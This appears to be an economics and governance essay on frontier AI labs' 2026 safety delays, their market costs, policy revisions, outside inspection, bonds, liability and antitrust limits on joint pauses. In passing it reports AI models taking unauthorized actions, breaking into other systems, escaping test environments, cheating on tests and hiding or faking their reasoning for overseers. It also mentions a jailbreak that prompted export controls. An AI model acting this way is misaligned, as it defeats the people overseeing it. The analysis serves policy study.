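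Anthropic had paused some training by the start of September, after Claude took unauthorized actions. The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

The larger announcement came on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covered several decisions that news reports often merged into one:

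- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

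Amodei wrote that the company was delaying pretraining for six weeks to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the project's model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and apply them when the run begins.

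If Anthropic continues the two-week wait, it should matter more than the one-time pretraining delay because it applies to each new model. Lifland expects that following the rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

These estimates leave out the benefit Amodei emphasized. Six weeks of work that stops a thief from copying the weights is worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

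Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on November 27, judging by the price at which its finance chief sold shares that day.

- If every future profit arrived six weeks late and investors wanted a 10 percent yearly return, the loss would be about 1.2 percent of that value, or $19 billion.
- If profits slipped by only two to three days, as capabilities do in Lifland's estimate, the loss would be about $1 billion.
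- In Li Gan's race model, a lab that waited six weeks alone would lose almost 4 percent, or about $60 billion.

The last figure is probably much too high, because in Gan's model a delay holds up all of a lab's progress.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day. That added more than $100 billion to the company's value, more than the highest of these costs. But the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay itself, because index funds were about to buy the stock and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Investors may also have expected rivals to slow down.

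Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If Anthropic pays 150 such people $2 million a year each, the total is $300 million a year, or 0.02 percent of the company's value. Losing their work on models may cost the company more than their pay does.

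One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks refining them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators "employee-like access", and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. People with that access could in principle notice if a large training run started early.

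### The decisions compared

| Decision | Value of the firm | What it gave up | For how long | Can the firm reverse it? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds the first Claude, 2022 | A few billion dollars | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | At least seven months | It released Claude, but too late to be first | Nobody outside at the time |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | $1.2 trillion (investors' offer) | Research time | Until it trusts its safeguards | Yes | Mainly its own staff |
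| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | $1.2 trillion (investors' offer) | A finished model | Replacement came in about seven weeks | Yes | Anyone can see that it was not released, but only OpenAI has the test results |
| Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | A small fraction of OpenAI's | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Permanent for this model | Yes, by retraining, as can others | Anyone can test the model, but not the unfiltered version |
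| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | $1.6 trillion | Time against rivals | At least six weeks | Yes, on any day | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | $1.6 trillion | Sales of new models | Until its filters improve | Yes | Customers see the gap but not the reason |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models for research, November 2026 | $1.6 trillion | New models' help with research | 14 days for each model | Yes, since it is an experiment | Staff and embedded evaluators |

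The labs can end nearly all of their 2026 decisions when they choose, so they keep control of the cost.

### Delays that the government imposed

Some of the year's best-known delays were not the labs' choice. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and give customers access one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

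In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations, because the model was good at finding security flaws and those organizations could use it to fix their own systems. In early June it offered the public a related model, Fable 5, with extra guardrails. Days later the administration put both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic shut off access. Techdirt reported that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told the government about it. Amazon thus helped cause a shutdown that must have cost it money.

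Anyone who counts delays as evidence of a lab's character has to separate those it chose for safety from those it was forced into, which is often hard from outside. Amodei has listed costly choices that Anthropic made for safety, including the delay of Mythos, aggressive filters against biological weapons and the dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, had forced several of the choices.

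### How the written policies changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are published rules about which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. The table lists the main versions of each, with the company's latest valuation by investors at the time.

| Version | Firm's value | Main changes | If rivals take fewer precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | About $4 billion | Promise to pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind. Tests at least every three months | May loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly |
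| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | About $18 billion | Clearer danger thresholds. Tests every six months | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones, but must say so and press for regulation |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | More thresholds for weapons and AI research | Same |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | $61.5 billion | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Same |
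| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | $380 billion | Drops the promise to pause alone. Adds regular public risk reports | Holds back mainly if it leads the race and the danger is significant |
| OpenAI's first version, December 2023 | $86 billion | Releases only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | No clause |
| OpenAI's second version, April 2025 | $300 billion | Drops persuasion as a tracked danger. Requires safeguards during development at the highest level | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

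Anthropic loosened its safety policy most in February 2026, when it abandoned its promise to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going. The company also said that no single lab could achieve some of the strongest protections. Kaplan's argument matches the race models.

The change in May 2025 looks more self-serving. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, when it first had to meet that standard. But it also applied the stricter protections to that model as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

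Mowshowitz records a dispute over the 2026 changes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitments and written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI's clause about rivals requires the company to first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI said the 2025 revision focused more sharply on the most severe risks, and that it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent model releases.

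The two OpenAI versions are hard to compare for strictness. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated a model's risk after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, it rates what the model can do and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its highest rating, "Critical", for the first time, to Astra. It strengthened the safeguards in response but still released the model that month. A reader of the 2023 version might have expected OpenAI not to release a model that dangerous, although OpenAI could answer that the safeguards had lowered the risk enough.

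The incident with Hugging Face then led OpenAI to tighten its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools, and that the July incident showed that sealed-off test environments could not contain its most capable models.

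Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, then delayed a training run unilaterally nine months later. Amodei said the company did this to hold itself to a higher standard than it had been meeting. A lab's written promises are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, since it may do more or less than it promised.

### What employees say

Many employees of both labs doubt that the delays are long enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many colleagues no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

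The sources worry because training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching.

Researchers and employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delayed pretraining.

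The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. But employees who own stock have a financial reason to keep such doubts quiet, which makes their account more credible. The fear about profit is a prediction, though, and Mills does not describe a case of executives overruling their staff to release a dangerous model.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a letter that staff at several frontier labs signed in the summer of 2026, arguing that the world may at some point need to slow AI development. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, and that a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI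 lab.

One remedy under discussion at both companies is to keep the strongest models for internal use. The lab would lose sales but could still use the models to speed up its research, so it would give up much less than if it stopped training. However, the most dangerous systems would still be running inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

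### Did market value make a difference?

Two labs worth about a trillion dollars each postponed a model within ten weeks of each other, so a valuation that high doesn't always prevent a delay. Critics also can't dismiss every safety measure as marketing, since a shelved model and a delayed training run cost real money.

It is much harder to tell whether a higher valuation makes labs more or less careful. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI rose almost continuously while they were revising their policies, so any change, looser or tighter, would have coincided with a rise. Anthropic was worth about 95 times as much in February 2026 as when it first promised to pause. Over the same period, its competitors multiplied, Washington turned against regulation, and Anthropic's models became far more capable. Any of these changes could explain why the company withdrew the promise, and Kaplan's explanation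 was about competitors.

The July incident and the other summer failures probably explain the delays of 2026 better than market value does. Labs whose models had just broken into other people's systems had an obvious reason to stop and check. According to Johnson, models also escaped from tests at Google and Meta. Both companies are worth more than OpenAI, but neither made any of the best-known pauses. This is weak evidence against the idea that more valuable firms are more careful, though Google and Meta may have delayed models without announcing it.

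Labs usually tell the public when they delay a model, but they have strong reasons not to disclose that they released one despite their staff's doubts. Counting announced delays therefore makes labs look more careful than they are.

Labs delayed GPT-2 by nine months and the first Claude by at least seven, while most delays in 2026 have lasted weeks. This fits the theory that waiting costs a more valuable firm more money. But the field also moves much faster now, so six weeks may be as large a share of a lab's lead as six months was in 2022.

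By most estimates, each of these delays cost its lab about 1 percent of its value or less. No lab worth a trillion dollars has accepted a loss of 5 or 10 percent for safety, or publicly faced a choice that clearly required one. Anthropic may come closer to such a choice in January. Amodei has said the company could extend its delay then if it is not satisfied with its progress. An extension would be harder to explain to investors than the original delay, and rivals would have had more time to catch up.

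## What would make a promise of costly safety believable?

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and it withdrew the promise in 2026. The promise may have been sincere, but people can mean a promise when they make it and still gain by breaking it later. Economists have studied this problem for decades.

### Why sincere promises fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet. The kidnapper can't rely on this promise, because both of them know the victim will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess a shameful secret that the kidnapper could reveal. The victim would then lose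 something by talking, so the kidnapper can safely let him go.

Schelling applied the same idea to companies. Law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not sue it for breaking its word.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that well-meaning governments have the same trouble. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the best policy is then to protect the houses. Builders foresee this, so they go ahead and build. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

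A lab's promise to delay a dangerous model is time-inconsistent too. When the lab makes the promise, it reassures regulators, customers and staff while giving up little. By the time such a model is ready, the lab has already received those benefits, so it weighs only what it would lose by waiting against the danger it would avoid. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how Anthropic replaced its pledge with a roadmap of goals that it calls nonbinding and some safeguards that it now presents as recommendations for the whole industry.

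Governments usually deal with time inconsistency by giving the decision to someone with different motives. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a country should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles an independent central bank, and one trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve. But the trustees can only choose directors, whereas a central bank sets interest rates itself.

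### How much a lab would have to forfeit

In the earlier example, a firm worth $1.5 trillion loses $30 billion by delaying a model and saves $7.5 billion on average by lowering the risk of a ruinous accident. It would therefore gain $22.5 billion by breaking a promise to delay. The promise becomes believable if the firm would lose at least that much by breaking it.

The forfeit has to be larger if the firm might get away with it. V, d and c again stand for market value, delay cost and the cut in the chance of ruin, and q is the chance that someone catches the breach. The smallest sufficient forfeit is

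F = (d − c) × V / q.

With d at 2 percent and c at half a percent, the formula gives these amounts:

| Firm's value | Certain to be caught | Caught half the time | Caught one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $22.5 billion | $45 billion | $225 billion |

The penalty needed to make a firm keep its promise grows in proportion to the firm's value. A $1 billion fine would be enough for the smaller firm even if it expected to escape detection half the time, but too small for the larger firm even if detection were certain.

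Suppose rivals delay too, and the cost falls to 0.3 percent of the firm's value, or $4.5 billion. That is less than the $7.5 billion the firm saves, so it would agree to a joint delay even without a penalty.

The agreement is harder to keep than to make. Once its rivals have stopped, the firm could secretly carry on and gain a head start. If that head start is worth as much as the one it would have lost by waiting alone, the firm gains $30 billion by cheating and loses safety worth $7.5 billion to it, so the forfeit needed to deter cheating is again $22.5 billion. A joint delay holds without penalties only if rivals would notice cheating quickly and restart their own work, which would eliminate the head start.

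### Outside inspection

Inspection raises q, the chance of being caught. The most thorough inspection so far was by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

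METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

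The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, but labs' promises often depend on thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lab that decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold can avoid a costly promise without openly breaking it, which is harder to do when an inspector publishes a different answer.

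The public still has to take most of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

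Terms have varied from one review to the next:

- In March 2026 METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several of the arguments weak.
- For a pilot study of four labs, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.
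- Before an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication altogether. It made no redactions.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up research could make the race more dangerous. An inspection can also be useful when its evidence stays confidential. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep most of what they see secret but still report whether a country has diverted nuclear material. But governments accept those inspectors under treaties, while a lab can stop inviting METR back. That gives an evaluator some reason to be gentle, even if it doesn't collect fees from the companies it checks, as Iowa's oil inspectors did.

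A promise to delay a training run should be easier to check than a claim about research speed. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so someone with access to the data centers would almost certainly notice it. But inspection makes the promise believable only if a lab caught breaking it would lose something.

### Money held as a bond

Companies routinely deposit money that they lose if they break a contract, and a lab could do the same for safety. The firm in the example could place $22.5 billion with a neutral party, which would give the money to charity if the firm started a specified training run before an agreed date.

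A bond in shares would rise in value with the firm, while a cash bond would become too small. If Anthropic put 1.5 percent of its stock, about 270 million shares, in trust, the bond would be worth $22.5 billion at a market value of $1.5 trillion and $45 billion at $3 trillion.

Whether such a bond worked would depend on three details. The condition for forfeiting it has to be something an outsider can check, such as the start of a training run above a certain size. The recipient has to want the money enough to enforce the terms, because a friendly one could agree to waive them. And the exceptions have to be narrow, although a lab might have a good reason to break its promise, such as needing a stronger model to defend against attacks by someone else's. One compromise would be a small forfeit for emergencies and a large one otherwise, but someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

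No lab is known to have posted a bond to back a safety promise. Anthropic's contracts instead penalize delay. Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, which is more than the $22.5 billion in the example.

A lab that breaks a promise also risks damaging its reputation, but the damage has been small so far. Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled in the nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause.

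### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability adds little to the owners' fear of ruin when the potential harm is $10 trillion, because courts cannot collect more than the firm owns. Compulsory insurance could give owners more reason to be careful, since a careless firm would pay higher premiums before any accident.

In the example, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the insurance premium by $22.5 billion. The delay cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, so a fair premium would fall that far only if the policy covered $4.5 trillion of harm to other people. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have roughly $0.7 trillion of capital in total. Insurance could still work well for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, and the precautions that prevent those may prevent some larger ones.

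The nuclear industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a serious reactor accident and companies would not build reactors without coverage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident, of which the government would pay $500 million. Operators now pay for the coverage themselves. Each site buys $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion.

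The cap leaves most of the cost of a very bad accident uncovered. Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion, about twelve times the American pool. A similar cap for AI would make insurance available, but it would also reduce the penalty for carelessness and so make a promise of costly safety less believable.

The shared pool may be the more useful part of the precedent, because it makes each operator pay for the others' accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and grades all their plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, is about this institute. An AI pool would similarly give each lab a reason to watch how careful its rivals were. Electric utilities could share their methods freely because they seldom competed for the same customers,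 but AI labs would find that much harder.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system does limited damage in a way that could have been disastrous, courts should add punitive damages for the risk. If an incident did $10 million of damage and had one chance in a thousand of doing $10 trillion, the addition would be $10 billion. The firm would pay before a catastrophe left it unable to. Courts would have to estimate the chance of disaster, though, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In this example they would be a thousand times the compensation.

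### Agreements among rivals

A joint delay does little harm to each lab, and many people inside the labs want one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that these workers, including some senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), lab leaders by September were increasingly describing a race they could not safely slow alone.

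A contract among the labs, the obvious solution, may be a crime. The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not override that decision in the name of safety.

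Competitors have also used cooperation to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced smog, under an arrangement they had presented as joint research on pollution. The companies settled without admitting the charge. AI labs that agree on when to adopt expensive monitoring could similarly end up agreeing to adopt it late.

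US law leaves several routes open:

- Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that limits competition.
- They may share warnings. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to cause trouble.
- They may ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance.
- The government may sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The federal emergency agency did this in 2020 for makers of medical supplies.

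The labs have asked for a broader antitrust exemption than they need. Gold reported that they were raising antitrust in Washington in the third quarter of 2026. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed structured safety talks until the federal government takes charge. The labs need permission only to agree on training and testing, so prices, customers and wages can stay under the ordinary antitrust rules.

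### What the law requires now

A statute binds every lab in its territory and raises no antitrust problem. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's duties for developers of the most capable models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The table compares the largest fines with the value of a $1.5 trillion firm.

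| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Largest fine | Share of the firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 0.00007% |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 0.0002% |
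| European Union | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue | just over 0.13% |

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion, or 9 percent of the $22.5 billion forfeit in the example. California would have to prove 22,500 violations to match that forfeit. The New York legislature's original bill had fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but negotiations with the governor cut them.

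California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a promise written there has some legal force. But the developer may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law discourages a lab from secretly breaking a promise but doesn't stop it from openly withdrawing one, as Anthropic did in February.

The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a stronger power than its fines. A lab with sales at Anthropic's present pace, a fifth of them in Europe, would lose about $13.5 billion from a one-year ban, more than six times the largest fine. But the Commission would have to be willing to cut off European businesses that relied on the model.

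Governments also have a commitment problem. Like the officials in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, they may announce a firm rule and then relent when enforcing it would hurt jobs and savings. Labs that expect this will prepare for the rule less seriously. A law that sets the penalty in advance and leaves enforcement to an independent agency is harder to abandon than one that depends on a minister's decision.

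### Proposals from the labs

By late 2026 the leading labs were all proposing limits that would also bind their rivals. In June Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Anthropic was then worth $965 billion and had just filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". In Mowshowitz's reading, the only part of pacing that the October prospectus offered unilaterally was embedded evaluators, which cost a valuable firm almost nothing.

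On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the plan does not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without an inspector or a penalty, the plan does not reduce a lab's incentive to cheat.

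OpenAI did propose a way to measure progress, a week after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that the first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and that perplexity measures how well it does so. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

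Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

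Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports the objection that perplexity misses a lot. It estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, freely downloadable models still gained capability 52 percent as fast as the best of them did overall. If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov was unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because labs keep getting more out of each chip.

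The exchange of data may matter more than the choice of measure. Schelling observed that people who cannot trust each other with one large promise can often start with a series of small ones, because whoever cheats on an early one loses the later ones. Two rivals have now each given up a commercial secret, and each can see that the other did.

Amodei wants Congress to pass what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes as the central idea of Amodei's November essay: a legal speed limit on AI that builds the next AI, modelled on the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying internally. Amodei would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January, though President Trump would still have to sign any law.

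The international agreement reached so far requires little of labs. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signers promised some outside testing and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help, since a lab that learns of a rival's accident can check its own models for the same fault.

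### Would joint limits protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect the leading labs want joint limits to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, warned that regulation could cement the largest companies' dominance.

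The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause could be profitable. Labs spend billions of dollars a year developing new models mainly because their rivals do. If they all cut this spending together, they could continue selling their existing models and keep much of the savings. Customers would get worse products than they would have under competition. A pause that stopped every lab at once would also prevent the labs that are behind from overtaking the leaders.

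A limit on capability, by contrast, stops the lab that reaches it first and lets the others keep going until they reach it too. If Anthropic were three months ahead and had to wait at the limit for three months, it would lose its whole lead. The limit would not affect a start-up far below it. Incumbents gain much more from a licence that costs the same for everyone, or from an exemption that lets them coordinate in private, than from a capability limit.

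The leader's choice among these designs is therefore some evidence of its motives. Anthropic leads, and it has criticized the only available measure for a capability limit. A sceptic could see self-interest in this, although Ivanov's estimate suggests the criticism is at least partly correct, and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. If Anthropic agreed to a better measure that stopped it before its rivals, that would be stronger evidence of good faith than anything it has published.
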